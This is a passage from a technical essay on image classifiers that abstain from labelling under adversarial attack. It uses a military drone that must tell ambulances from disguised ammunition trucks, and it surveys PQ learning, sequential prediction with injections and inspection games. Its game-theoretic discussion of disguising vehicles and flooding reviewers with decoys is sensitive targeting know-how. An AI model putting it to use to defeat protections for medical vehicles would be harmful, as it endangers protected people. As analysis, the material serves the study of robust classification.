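2. Look for a rival classifier that agrees with it on every training picture but disagrees on as many as possible of the test pictures not yet set aside.
3. If they disagree on more than a chosen share of the batch, say 6%, abstain wherever they disagree and return to step 2.
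4. Otherwise stop, and let the original classifier label the rest.

The algorithm finds the rival by training a classifier on many copies of each training picture with its usual label, plus one copy of each remaining test picture with the original classifier's label flipped. The many copies force the rival to agree with the original classifier on the training pictures, and the flipped labels reward it for disagreeing on the test pictures.

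Few errors remain when Rejectron stops. The true rule is a possible rival because it agrees with the original classifier on all the training pictures. If the classifier were still wrong on more than 6% of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on more than 6%, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron also seldom abstains on new ordinary pictures, because they come from the same source as the training pictures, on which it never abstains. It finishes quickly, in at most 16 rounds, because each round sets aside more than 6% of the batch.

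Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of task PQ learning, where P is the distribution of training inputs and Q the distribution of test inputs. A PQ learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, keep the sum of two rates below a small number ε: the share of inputs from Q that it labels wrongly and the share of inputs from P on which it abstains. The definition sets no limit on abstentions under Q, because an enemy could send only unfamiliar vehicles, and abstaining on all of them would then be right. The abstention rate on Q is still provably at most the rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the smallest share of inputs that would have to change to turn P into Q.

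How small ε can be depends on the number of training examples, n, and on how flexible the set of candidate classifiers is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. Straight lines dividing a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can label three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways, but can't label any four points in all sixteen.

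When test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, the error rate shrinks roughly like d/n. Rejectron's rates shrink only like the square root of d/n, ignoring logarithms, so halving them takes about four times as much data. For n = 100,000, d = 10 and a failure probability of 0.01, the formula for a batch altered by an adversary gives about 5.9% both for errors and for abstentions on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the square root for every set of candidates, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs.

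The batch has to be large too. When the enemy can alter the batch, the lower bound proved by Goldwasser and colleagues depends on the number of training inputs or the number of test inputs, whichever is smaller. An army with 100,000 training pictures and 50 vans on the road today is in much the same position as an army with 50 training pictures. It could pool a month of footage. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest something similar for offensive images, where a daily check can flag material for later inspection. Pooling would help analysts find a trick after the enemy has used it, but too late for the drone that had to classify the first van.

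They also tried the idea on handwritten letters. Their simulated enemy took one misclassified example of each of eight letters and made 3,000 copies of each example, changing one pixel in each copy. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier that decides where to abstain without looking at the batch, had an error rate of 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the set with the copies. A simple relative of Rejectron, which trained one model to tell the training letters from the test letters, could keep both errors and needless abstentions low. Enemy vehicles would vary more than these copies, so the experiment mainly confirms that the weakness exists.

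### A price for each abstention

PQ learning omits the penalty for abstaining that was central to Chow's rule. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, restore this penalty as α and aim to minimise the average loss over the batch.

Min-max abstention starts with every candidate rule that fits the training data. For any pattern of abstentions, it calculates the largest loss that could result if any one of these candidates were the true rule. It then picks the pattern with the smallest worst-case loss. The calculation uses only the training data and the unlabelled batch, so the designer does not need to know which inputs the adversary has tampered with.

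The method still does almost as well as if the designer knew which inputs were corrupted. It could abstain on exactly those inputs, for a loss of α each, plus the loss from errors on the ordinary inputs, which standard learning theory shows is small. The method picks the pattern of abstentions with the lowest worst-case loss over the candidate rules, so its worst-case loss can't exceed that total. The true rule is one of the candidates, so the actual loss can't exceed the total either.

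With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss is at most

α × (share of inputs corrupted) + (2d log₂ 2n + log₂ 1/δ)/n.

If there are 100,000 training pictures and a batch of 100,000 test pictures, with d = 10, α = 0.1, 5% of the batch corrupted and a failure probability of 0.01, the first term is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. In the second, log₂ 200,000 is about 17.6 and log₂ 100 is about 6.6, so the term is (352.2 + 6.6)/100,000, or about 0.0036. The total is about 0.0086, compared with about 0.07 from Rejectron's guarantee at its standard setting. Kalai and Kanade avoid the square root because they minimise the loss on the test batch directly and put no separate limit on abstentions for ordinary inputs.

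Over the whole batch, 0.0086 comes to about 860 units of loss. That could mean 8,600 abstentions and no errors, or 860 errors and no abstentions, and all 860 errors could be ambulances that the system labelled "military". The basic argument also works with unequal penalties, so a designer could set the penalty for that mistake at 20, as in the earlier example with invented figures. But the second term could then be 20 times larger, about 0.07, which would be much more than the loss from abstaining on the corrupted pictures.

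A VC dimension of 10 is also very optimistic. A linear rule that uses nine measurements of a vehicle has that dimension, but neural networks for photographs have millions of adjustable weights and usually a far higher VC dimension. With d = 10,000 and the other values unchanged, the second term is about 3.5. Getting every label wrong gives a loss of only 1, so the bound is then uninformative. The theorem shows that a system can handle corrupted inputs with little more loss than it would incur by abstaining on them, but it can't give a useful guarantee for a realistic image classifier.

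### Inputs that arrive one at a time

A drone usually has to decide about one van before it sees the next. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) introduced the adversarial injection model for this situation. In each of T rounds, the enemy either lets through an ordinary input, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, or injects one of its own choosing. The system gives a label or abstains, then learns the true label, but it is never told which inputs the enemy injected. Every wrong label counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary.

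Without abstention, the system may keep making mistakes in this game even when the rule is simple. Suppose everything below some unknown point on a line is negative and everything above it is positive. The adversary can keep choosing a point in the middle of the uncertain stretch, and the system may misclassify it every time. If there is no penalty for abstaining on injected inputs, the system can abstain in these rounds.

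Goel and colleagues found an algorithm whose total error is of order d² log T if the system is given the distribution of ordinary inputs. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) later corrected inaccuracies in their proofs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) improved the result to order d log T mistakes and an average of at most two abstentions on ordinary inputs, however many inputs the adversary injects.

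The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules and a number that measures how much those rules could still disagree about ordinary inputs. For each new input, it computes what the number would become if the true label were "military" and if it were "protected". If both results are more than three quarters of the current number, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label with the larger result. If that label is wrong, the number falls by at least a quarter. The number starts no higher than (1 + T)^d and can't go below 1, which limits how many wrong labels the algorithm can give. Both results are rarely high enough for it to abstain on an ordinary input, so it makes few needless abstentions.

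For d = 10 and a million rounds, this allows at most 480 mistakes. For 100 million rounds, it allows 640.

The requirement to know the ordinary distribution is demanding. An army would need to know how often each kind of picture turns up in normal traffic, and a fuel shortage or a wave of refugees could change that within days. The army can't simply estimate the distribution from the inputs it has seen, because the enemy has contaminated them. Blanchard and colleagues show that an enemy who injects many copies of one picture can drive a natural estimate of the remaining uncertainty to zero, even though the system has learned nothing new.

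Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, proved that for any algorithm that isn't given the ordinary distribution, the expected total error can be of order √T, even when d = 1. If the number of inputs T rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, √T grows tenfold, while log T grows by half.

The proof builds a situation in which labelling and abstaining are both risky. With T = 10,000 rounds, for example, it uses a tree in which every branching point has 100 branches. One secret path runs from the root to the top. Points on the path are positive and all others are negative. The adversary splits the rounds into 100 blocks of 100. In each block, the inputs are drawn at random from the 100 branches at the next point along the path, and exactly one of those branches is positive. The adversary picks one block at random to be the ordinary one and injects all the others.

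The system receives the same information whichever block is ordinary. If it abstains, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the round was ordinary and the abstention counts as an error. If it answers "negative", there is about a 1 in 100 chance that it is wrong, at least until the positive branch has appeared. Learning the answer in one block doesn't help in the next, because all the branches there are new. The expected number of errors is therefore of order 1/100 per round whatever the system does, and of order 100 over the 10,000 rounds.

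The proof uses a worst case designed for the purpose, and real traffic is unlikely to resemble it. The model also gives the system no clean training data, whereas an army would normally have some footage it trusts, as PQ learning assumes. But the proof does rule out a general guarantee that a system can start without clean data, learn from a contaminated stream and still make few errors.

For a while it was unclear whether a total error of order √T was possible for rules in general. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every set of rules with a finite VC dimension d, with a total error of roughly order T^(3/4). Nine months later, Blanchard and colleagues reduced this to √(dT) and proved that it is the best possible, up to a constant factor. Both results assume that the adversary fixes its injections in advance. If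 it can react to the system, the known guarantees cover only sets of rules with extra structure, such as linear classifiers.

A designer can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Blanchard and colleagues show that a system can hold its mistakes to order T^a, for any a from 0 up to 1, if it accepts order dT^(1−a) abstentions on ordinary inputs. With a million inputs, d = 1 and a = 1/4, these bounds are of order 32 mistakes and 32,000 needless abstentions. An army that worries most about attacking ambulances might accept this if its reviewers could handle the extra work.

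Two of the model's assumptions fit war poorly. First, the system must find out when a label it gave was wrong, although Blanchard and colleagues allow the true label to stay hidden after an abstention. A truck that passes as an ambulance may drive away without anyone learning what it was. Second, abstaining carries no penalty. Their motivating example is a computer processor that guesses which instructions a program will need next, where declining to guess only means waiting as an ordinary processor would. But when a drone abstains by holding fire and an injected truck gets through, the loss in the model is still zero.

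### Faster algorithms

Rejectron and min-max abstention both rely on a subroutine that finds the best candidate for any set of labelled data. For many simple kinds of rule, this is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Developers can substitute ordinary neural-network training, but then the proofs no longer apply. Researchers have therefore been looking for PQ learners that provably run quickly, and two papers from May 2026 made progress.

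*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that first trains a classifier and then looks for regions that hold far more test inputs than training inputs. It searches separately among the inputs that the classifier labels positive and those labeled negative. The algorithm abstains on any such region and repeats the search until it finds no more. Each step removes many test inputs and few training inputs, so needless abstentions stay rare.

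One of the problems they speed up is learning rules such as "protected if it has a red cross and no gun, or a white flag and no gun". For a rule of size s, the exponent in the running time drops from about √s to about (log s)². For rules that combine a fixed number of linear tests, they give the first efficient PQ learner. These speeds require the training inputs to follow a convenient distribution. In the example, every combination of features would have to be equally common, so half of all vehicles would have a red cross, which is far from true in photographs of a road.

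Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, ask whether it is easier to reject a whole batch than to pick out the suspicious inputs within it. For an army, this is the difference between switching the classifier off in one sector and abstaining on particular vans. They prove that, without assumptions about the training data, an efficient method for rejecting whole batches can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. When the method rejects a batch, it has detected some difference between the training and test inputs. They use this difference to build a very weak test for single inputs, then strengthen the test by dividing the inputs into regions and repeating the process.

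Efficient PQ learning of linear classifiers, with no assumptions about the training data, would mean solving problems that researchers have been unable to solve for decades. Because of the equivalence, an efficient whole-batch method for these classifiers looks just as unlikely. Klivans and colleagues avoid this difficulty by letting the learner query the true label of any input before it sees the test batch. For protected status, someone would have to say whether a made-up picture of a van shows a real ambulance, and there may be no right answer.

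*Learning When to Stop* (2026) also applies PQ learning to imitation learning, where a system copies an expert's actions and may need to stop when conditions change. Faster algorithms make the guarantees more practical where their assumptions hold, but the guarantees still depend on the assumption that matters most for disguises.

### When the picture does not determine the label

In their basic form, all of these guarantees assume that a fixed rule assigns one true label to each input. The enemy may choose which pictures the system sees, but it can't change their true labels. Goldwasser and colleagues state this assumption and give a case where it is reasonable, because under US law, whether an explicit image is illegal depends only on the image. But whether a van is a lawful target depends on what it is carrying and doing, which may not be visible.

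Suppose all 100,000 training pictures show vans with red crosses, and every van was an ambulance. The enemy then replaces 30% of the ambulances on the road with ammunition trucks that look exactly the same. The next 100,000 pictures have the same mix of images as the training set.

Rejectron looks for a second classifier that agrees with the training labels but disagrees with the first classifier on the batch. Pictures like these are all labeled "protected" in the training data, so it finds hardly any disagreement and accepts nearly everything. About 30% of its labels are wrong, although its guarantee would have allowed at most 5.9%. Min-max abstention fails in the same way, with a loss of about 0.30. No candidate classifier that fits the training data labels these vans as military, so abstaining on them appears to increase the loss without preventing any errors. If the assumption had held,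 the bound with 30% of inputs corrupted would have been 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.0036, or about 0.034. Abstaining on every van would have given a loss of 0.10.

In Tramèr's terms, the ambulance and the truck are at distance zero and have different labels. No detector can label both correctly, so none can be robust on both at any distance. In the injection model, the problem arises when the system learns that one of two identical vans was military and the other protected. No single rule fits both labels, so a system that uses both to narrow its candidate rules has none left, and the argument that limits its mistakes no longer holds.

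Some results allow for a few labels that the rule gets wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best candidate is wrong on a share η of both the training and the test inputs, no method can guarantee that the error rate and the rate of needless abstention are both below √(η/8). This limit is 5% if 2% of vans with red crosses are military, as in the earlier example, and about 19% if 30% are. The designer must also know an upper bound on η in advance, but the enemy can raise η by painting red crosses on more trucks.

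Heinzler extends the injection model to noisy labels, which flip at random, for rules that cut a line at a single point. Random flips suit honest recording errors better than an adversary who decides how many trucks to disguise. The error bound of Chandrasekaran and colleagues remains valid under a perfect disguise, because it includes the test error of the candidate that does best on the training and test data combined. With 30% of the vans disguised and none in the training data, that term alone is 0.30, which is just the error the disguise causes.

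More information can make the assumption hold again. If the input also includes the reply to a coded radio call, and the enemy can't fake that reply, the system can tell the truck from the ambulance. Without such information, the choice between labelling the vans and abstaining depends on the disguise rate and the harm from each mistake, and the system can't learn either from more of the same pictures.

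## Models of how often to abstain when real and feigned protection look the same

An adversarial example like those in the previous section still shows an ambulance after a small change, but the classifier no longer labels it "protected". A good disguise causes the opposite error, where the vehicle is now an ammunition truck but the classifier still labels it "protected". Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call inputs of the second kind invariance-based adversarial examples. They show that defending a model against the first kind can make it more vulnerable to the second.

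Suppose a classifier is given three pictures taken from above. The first shows an ambulance at noon, the second shows the same ambulance at dusk, and the third shows a plain van at noon. Nearly every pixel differs between the first and second pictures, while the third differs from the first only in the few pixels where the red cross was. If distance is the total change across all pixels, the plain van is closer to the first picture than the ambulance at dusk is. A classifier that labels the first picture "protected" and ignores all changes up to the size of the red cross must also label the plain van "protected". With a lower limit, it may get the ambulance at dusk wrong. A measure that always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier,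 because anyone who had it could label each new picture by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

They tested this on handwritten digits, using a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change below a certain size could alter its answer. One of the researchers edited 50 digits within that limit to turn them into different digits, and 40 people judged the altered images. The model's answers matched the judges' on only 12% of the hand-edited digits, and on 63% of digits that a program had altered. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it kept the model's answer the same even when the digit had changed. On digits altered within the same limit that people now read differently, an undefended network's answers matched people's 51% of the time, while those of five more robust models matched between 8% and 27% of the time.

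A perfect disguise is the extreme case, in which the true class changes but the image doesn't. It falls outside the definition that Tramèr and colleagues use, because they treat human judgement of the image as the truth, and people would be fooled too. No classifier can separate the real vans from the disguised ones, so the designer can only decide how to treat all vans that look like this.

### Three choices for one marked van

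The best choice depends on the disguise rate and on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose we assign invented penalties of 100 for treating a real ambulance as military and 10 for treating a disguised vehicle as protected. Abstaining sends the vehicle to review, which always identifies it correctly but carries a penalty of 1. Correct treatment carries no penalty.

If the disguise rate is *q*, treating a marked van as protected has an expected loss of 10*q*, and treating it as military has an expected loss of 100(1 − *q*). Review has a loss of 1, so it is the best of the three options when *q* is between 10% and 99%.

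| Disguise rate | Treat as protected | Review | Treat as military |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.2 | 1 | 98 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 70 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 1 | 1 |

This is Chow's rule with unequal penalties. Without review, the system should spare marked vans until about 91% of them are military. The enemy could then run ten disguised trucks for every real ambulance without being attacked, a severe case of the compliance paradox. Above 99%, attacking without review has the lowest expected penalty, but the legal duty to verify targets would still require a check whenever one was feasible.

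### When the disguise rate changes

If the disguise rate rises from 2% to 30%, the system should switch from treating marked vans as protected to seeking review. But a model calibrated when the rate was 2% still outputs a 2% probability of disguise, as in the first section's example, so the system keeps treating every van as protected. The resulting loss is 3,000 per 1,000 vans, compared with 1,000 if the system sought review.

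Someone who knows the new rate of disguise can correct the model's output without retraining it, provided that ambulances and disguised trucks each look as they did before and only their proportions have changed. By Bayes' rule, the corrected odds are the model's odds multiplied by the new odds of disguise and divided by the old odds. A rise from 2% to 30% multiplies the odds by 21. If the disguise is perfect, the model reports 2% for every van, and the correction raises them all to 30%. If it is imperfect, the model gives different vans different scores. The correction then raises a 5% chance of being military to 52.5%, and a 0.5% chance to 9.5%, which is just too low for review.

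A system that never reviews anything may never detect the new rate. Reviewing a random 50 of the 1,000 vans would cost 50. The sample would contain, on average, one disguised truck at a rate of 2% and 15 at a rate of 30%, so a jump that large would be hard to miss. However, the enemy can paint more trucks as soon as the sample is complete.

### What the reviewer can see

Review does not help if the disguise is perfect and the reviewer sees only what the classifier sees. It adds a loss of 1, and the system still has to make the original choice. At a disguise rate of 30%, the average loss per van is 4 with review and 3 if the system treats the van as protected straight away.

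Even a fairly accurate reviewer may not be worth consulting. Suppose the reviewer correctly identifies 90% of trucks and 90% of ambulances. At a disguise rate of 30%, 1,000 marked vans include 300 trucks and 700 ambulances, and the reviewer calls 270 of the trucks and 70 of the ambulances military. Acting on these verdicts would save 2,700 by stopping trucks but cost 7,000 in mistakes about ambulances. The system should therefore treat all the vans as protected whatever the reviewer says, which makes the review useless. With these costs, the reviewer is worth consulting only when the disguise rate is between about 58% and 98%.

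### An enemy who responds

The enemy can change the disguise rate in response to how often the defender reviews. Economists and political scientists study similar conflicts, such as those between police and criminals, as inspection games. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) describes the standard version, in which citizens decide whether to commit a crime and inspectors decide whether to pay for a check.

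Suppose the enemy gains 5 if a disguised truck gets through, loses 10 if a reviewer discovers it, and gains nothing from an undisguised truck. If the defender never reviews, the enemy should disguise every truck. If the defender reviews every marked van, the enemy should disguise none, but then the defender is wasting money and should stop reviewing. So in the game's only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

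If the defender reviews a share *y* of marked vans, a disguised truck earns the enemy 5(1 − *y*) − 10*y* on average, which is zero when *y* is one third. Reviewing a van and treating it as protected are equally good for the defender when 10*q* = 1, meaning that 10% of marked vans are disguised trucks. With 900 real ambulances on the road, the enemy therefore disguises 100 trucks. The defender reviews about 333 of the 1,000 marked vans and catches about 33 trucks. The other 67 get through, for a loss of about 667. The reviews add about 333, which brings the total loss to 1,000, or 1 per van.

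A confidence threshold can't send just a third of the vans to review, because they all look the same and any threshold sends either all of them or none. The system has to pick vans at random. The right share to review depends on the enemy's gains and losses, which no set of training pictures contains.

Paradoxically, a harsher penalty for discovery in this game lets the defender review less but doesn't reduce disguise. If the enemy loses 40 instead of 10 when discovered, the equilibrium review rate falls from one in three to one in nine, while the disguise rate stays at 10%. Lowering the defender's loss per review to 0.5 would reduce the disguise rate to 5%.

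Ishikawa and Fontanari tried to resolve this paradox by replacing perfectly rational players with populations whose members copy whoever is doing better. In very large populations, the rates of crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium and never settle. Recalibrating a classifier each month on the previous month's data might cause a similar cycle. In small populations, chance eventually ends the cycle, and large penalties make it more likely that crime dies out.

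When inspectors are very rare, the outcome depends on whether crime starts above or below a threshold, which would be a disguise rate of 10% in the ambulance example. Crime dies out if it starts above the threshold, but if it starts below, inspectors find too little to make checking worthwhile, so they stop and crime takes over. A disguise rate of 2% would then be a worse starting point than 30%. But this result depends on members only copying each other. Under that assumption nobody can start inspecting again once everyone has stopped, whereas an army can order its reviewers to resume.

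Real people also depart from the equilibrium. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009), 196 people played a version of the game for money. Some could steal from each other, and others could pay to inspect them. The theory predicted that a harsher punishment would leave theft at 50% and reduce inspections from 83% to 20%. Across 5,880 decisions, the harsher punishment reduced both, and it appeared to affect theft more than inspection. Harsher consequences for being discovered might therefore deter disguise after all, although military planners have more at stake than these players did and more time to think.

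### Changing the assumptions

The figures of one third and 10% assume that both sides know each other's payoffs, that each van is a separate encounter and that review doesn't delay any patients. They also assume that the enemy has enough trucks. If it has only 50 and disguises them all among 900 ambulances, the disguise rate is 5.3%. The drawbacks of review then outweigh its benefits, and every truck gets through.

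Reviewers may also miss some disguises. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) assumes that each inspection catches the violator only with some probability. Suppose reviewers spot half of the disguised trucks they check and never mistake an ambulance for a truck. Both equilibrium rates then double, so review becomes worthwhile only at a disguise rate of 20%, and the defender must review two thirds of marked vans to make disguise unprofitable. If reviewers spot fewer than a third of the disguised trucks, disguise is profitable even when the defender reviews every van.

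The defender can do better by committing to a review rate in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who announces a rate and decides each case with a randomising device that the other side can verify. If the defender commits to reviewing slightly more than a third of marked vans, the enemy would lose by disguising trucks, so it stops. The defender's loss falls from 1 per van to about one third, because only reviews now contribute to it.

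This commitment may be hard to keep because, once it deters disguise, every review finds a real ambulance. A designer who tuned the abstention rule on the records of these reviews would see no benefit from review and remove it, which would make disguise worthwhile again.

### Reviewers who run out of time

In von Stengel's main model, the inspector has fewer inspections than there are opportunities for a violation, and the other side can count how many are left. Suppose the enemy has two opportunities to send a disguised truck and the reviewer has time for only one check. With the same gains and losses for the enemy, the reviewer should check the first opportunity with probability one quarter. This is lower than one third because using the check early makes the second opportunity safe for the enemy. If the reviewer commits to this plan, the enemy sends no disguised truck while the check is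 available, but sends one as soon as it has been used. The enemy earns 1.25 on average, compared with zero if review were unlimited.

An enemy can also use up the reviewers' time deliberately. Suppose the defender can review 400 vans a day, more than the 333 it needs to review in equilibrium. The enemy sends 600 harmless vans that make the classifier abstain and that nobody can tell apart from the other 1,000 without a review. The 400 reviews then cover a quarter of the 1,600 vans. If the defender treats the rest as protected, each disguised truck gains the enemy 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 10, or 1.25 on average. With 100 disguised trucks, the enemy comes out ahead if sending the 600 decoys reduces its payoff by less than 125 in total, or about 0.2 each. If the defender attacked unreviewed vans instead, it would fire on about 675 of the 900 real ambulances.

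Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Combating Informational Denial-of-Service (IDoS) Attacks*, model this tactic against operators who monitor computer systems for attacks. The attacker sends many feints to hide a few real attacks, and operators need uninterrupted time to tell them apart. Huang and Zhu propose making some alerts less noticeable, so that operators ignore them and examine the others properly. In their simulations, the risk was lowest when operators ignored some alerts.

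The same could apply to vans. If one arrives every minute and a proper check takes three minutes, a reviewer who switches to each new van never finishes a check, while one who ignores two of every three can check the third properly. But Huang and Zhu highlight alerts at regular intervals and give each alert a fixed probability of being a real attack. An enemy who worked out the schedule could send its trucks when the reviewer would ignore them, so the defender would need to choose vans at random.

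*RADAMS* (2021), a follow-up, distinguishes weaknesses that short-term training can reduce, such as poor security awareness, from those it can't, such as limited attention. This suggests that training reviewers would do little to protect them from a flood of decoys.

An enemy can also attack the rule that decides who handles each case. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, studied systems that pass each input to a model or to one of several experts. They found that small changes to an input could send it to the wrong expert, or to one chosen by the attacker. An enemy might use this to steer disguised trucks towards the least reliable reviewer. Their method, SARD, trains the system against the worst change within a size limit, and it made the systems they tested much more robust. SARD doesn't address a flood of unaltered pictures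 of real vans.

### When disguise is expensive

The inspection game leaves out the cost of the disguise. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) includes it in a model of strategic classification, in which people or organisations spend resources to change how they look to a classifier without changing what they are. The defender first announces a classifier and a rule for abstaining. Each agent then decides how much to alter its appearance, and gains 1 if the classifier accepts it. The defender loses 1 for each error and *c* for each abstention.

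They prove that the best abstention rule never leaves the defender worse off than having none, because the defender can choose a rule that never abstains. They also show that, if the classifier ranks cases correctly, a defender who expects disguise should abstain at least as much as one who expects honesty. Only the rule for accepted cases needs to change, because nobody would disguise themselves in order to be rejected. For the drone, the extra abstentions would therefore be on vans labelled "protected". This reasoning doesn't cover an enemy who makes civilians look armed, because that enemy wants the classifier to give the harmful label to the civilians.

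In a worked example, each agent has a score between −2 and 2, with all scores equally common, and is genuine if its score is above zero. *K* is the furthest an agent can move its score, so it is large when disguise is easy. The table shows the results for an abstention penalty of 0.3. The last two columns give the impostors' changes in score, averaged over all agents.

| *K* | Defender's loss without abstention | Loss with best abstention | Impostors' changes without abstention | Impostors' changes with abstention |
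| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

When *K* is 1, the defender abstains on all scores between −1 and 1. Impostors would have to move from below zero to 1, which is farther than they can go, so none of them tries. When *K* is 3, the best rule halves the number of impostors who get through, but those who do get through have to change more. When *K* is 5, every impostor can reach any score, and the defender gains nothing by abstaining. Red paint is cheap, so the case where *K* is 5 probably describes an enemy who needs only a convincing red cross.

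Alkarmi and colleagues derive exact results only for this one-dimensional example with a fixed classifier and equal penalties for both errors. Some genuine agents have to make an effort to look more genuine, and the defender's loss doesn't count that effort. A bigger problem for military use is that agents in the model gain nothing when the classifier abstains, whereas a disguised truck may get away while a drone holds fire.

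### What an abstention reveals

Alkarmi and colleagues assume that the enemy knows the classifier, but a real enemy might have to learn how it works by testing it. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) compares two rules that abstain on the same share of ordinary cases, such as 30%. One abstains near the boundary between the two classes, much as a confidence threshold does, and the other abstains at random.

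Random abstention doesn't stop an enemy who knows the boundary and wants the classifier to accept a case just inside it, because the enemy can keep trying until the classifier answers. Abstaining near the boundary stops this enemy if the abstention region covers every case the enemy could use.

The result can reverse when the enemy doesn't know the boundary, because the enemy can use abstentions near the boundary to locate it. Suppose the enemy wants a copy of the classifier with an error rate of at most ε, and let *d* be the VC dimension from the previous section. Ignoring smaller factors, the enemy needs about *d* log(1/ε) queries if the classifier abstains near the boundary, and up to about *d*/ε if it abstains at random. For ε = 1%, random abstention could force the enemy to make roughly 100 times as many queries.

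Gaikwad also proves that each rule gives the enemy some information that the other doesn't, and that mixing the two involves a trade-off. Using the random rule more often never makes the classifier easier to copy, and sometimes makes it harder, but an enemy who knows the boundary then needs fewer attempts. If the classifier uses the random rule for a tenth of queries and the boundary rule for the rest, with a 30% abstention budget, this enemy needs about 14 attempts on average.

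In simulations on two datasets, an attacker who knew the boundary always succeeded when the classifier abstained at random and never succeeded when it abstained near the boundary. In tests of copying a classifier on seven datasets, an attacker who was also given the nearest input with the opposite label needed about 5 to 200 times fewer queries to get within 2% of the original. That input reveals much more about the boundary than an abstention does, so the tests don't show how much abstentions alone would help an attacker copy the classifier.

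The theoretical gap also disappears in simple cases, such as when the classifier uses only one measurement, because its ordinary labels already let the enemy find the boundary quickly. The theorems cover only two-class classifiers whose rules don't change over time.

Random abstention deters a knowledgeable enemy in the inspection game because a review exposes the truck and the enemy loses 10. It fails in Gaikwad's model because the enemy loses nothing when the classifier abstains and can try again. To exploit abstentions, the enemy also has to notice them. If a drone behaves the same way after abstaining as after labelling a van "protected", the enemy probably learns much less.

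### Planning for the worst or relying on an estimate

A designer who doesn't trust any estimate of the disguise rate can choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. In the ambulance example, that policy is to review every marked van, which gives a loss of 1 per van whatever the enemy does. Treating every van as protected could give a loss of up to 10 per van, and treating every van as military could give a loss of up to 100.

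Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that making a fixed classifier abstain on a larger region lowers errors on tampered inputs but raises the combined rate of errors and abstentions on ordinary inputs, whichever region the designer adds. Their measure of error under attack doesn't count abstentions, so a system that always abstains gets a perfect score. They also assume that the designer knows the proportions of the two classes, but here the enemy controls those proportions.

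The next table shows the cost per 1,000 marked vans of reviewing different shares of them at random and treating the rest as protected. It again assumes that review always finds the truth.

| True disguise rate | Review none | Review one third | Review two thirds | Review all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 333 | 667 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 200 | 467 | 733 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
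| 30% | 3,000 | 2,333 | 1,667 | 1,000 |

A designer who relies on an estimate of 2% would review none of the vans. Compared with reviewing them all, this saves 800 if the estimate is right but loses 2,000 if the true rate is 30%. The estimate has to be right most of the time to justify that risk, and the enemy has a reason to distort it.

A designer who knows only that the rate is between 0% and 30% can compromise by reviewing two thirds of the vans. The loss is then at most 667 more than under the best policy for the true rate, compared with at most 1,000 more for reviewing every van and 2,000 more for reviewing none. Reviewing two thirds would also deter an enemy who gained less than 20 from a successful disguise, whereas the gain assumed earlier was 5. But it would take 667 reviews a day, and the reviewers in the overload example could manage only 400.

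## Laboratory tests of abstaining classifiers under attack

An enemy who can't disguise a truck as an ambulance may still be able to alter the truck's image just enough to fool a classifier. Researchers have studied such attacks in the laboratory for more than a decade, often testing whether the option to abstain helps a classifier withstand them. Many early successes did not last, because the simulated attackers in those tests had ignored the rule for abstaining.

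### How developers train a classifier to abstain

The simplest method is to train an ordinary classifier to give the right label a high probability, then apply a threshold as in the first section. Heng and Soh note that this needs no special training, so it works with any existing model. But the training does not reward the classifier for being unsure when it is about to make a mistake.

Developers can instead add a separate output for abstaining. During training, abstaining incurs a smaller loss than a wrong label, so the network learns to abstain on the kinds of picture it often mislabels. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) distinguishes one-stage methods, which train labelling and deferral together, from two-stage methods, which train the classifier first and then learn only when to pass a case on. A two-stage method would suit an army that has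 bought a classifier and can't retrain it.

Unlike either of these approaches, adversarial training prepares the classifier for an attacker by altering the training pictures. For each picture, a program searches for the small change that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier then learns to label the altered picture correctly. If the classifier can abstain, training can instead aim for the looser standard Tramèr uses for detectors, which also accepts an abstention on an altered picture.

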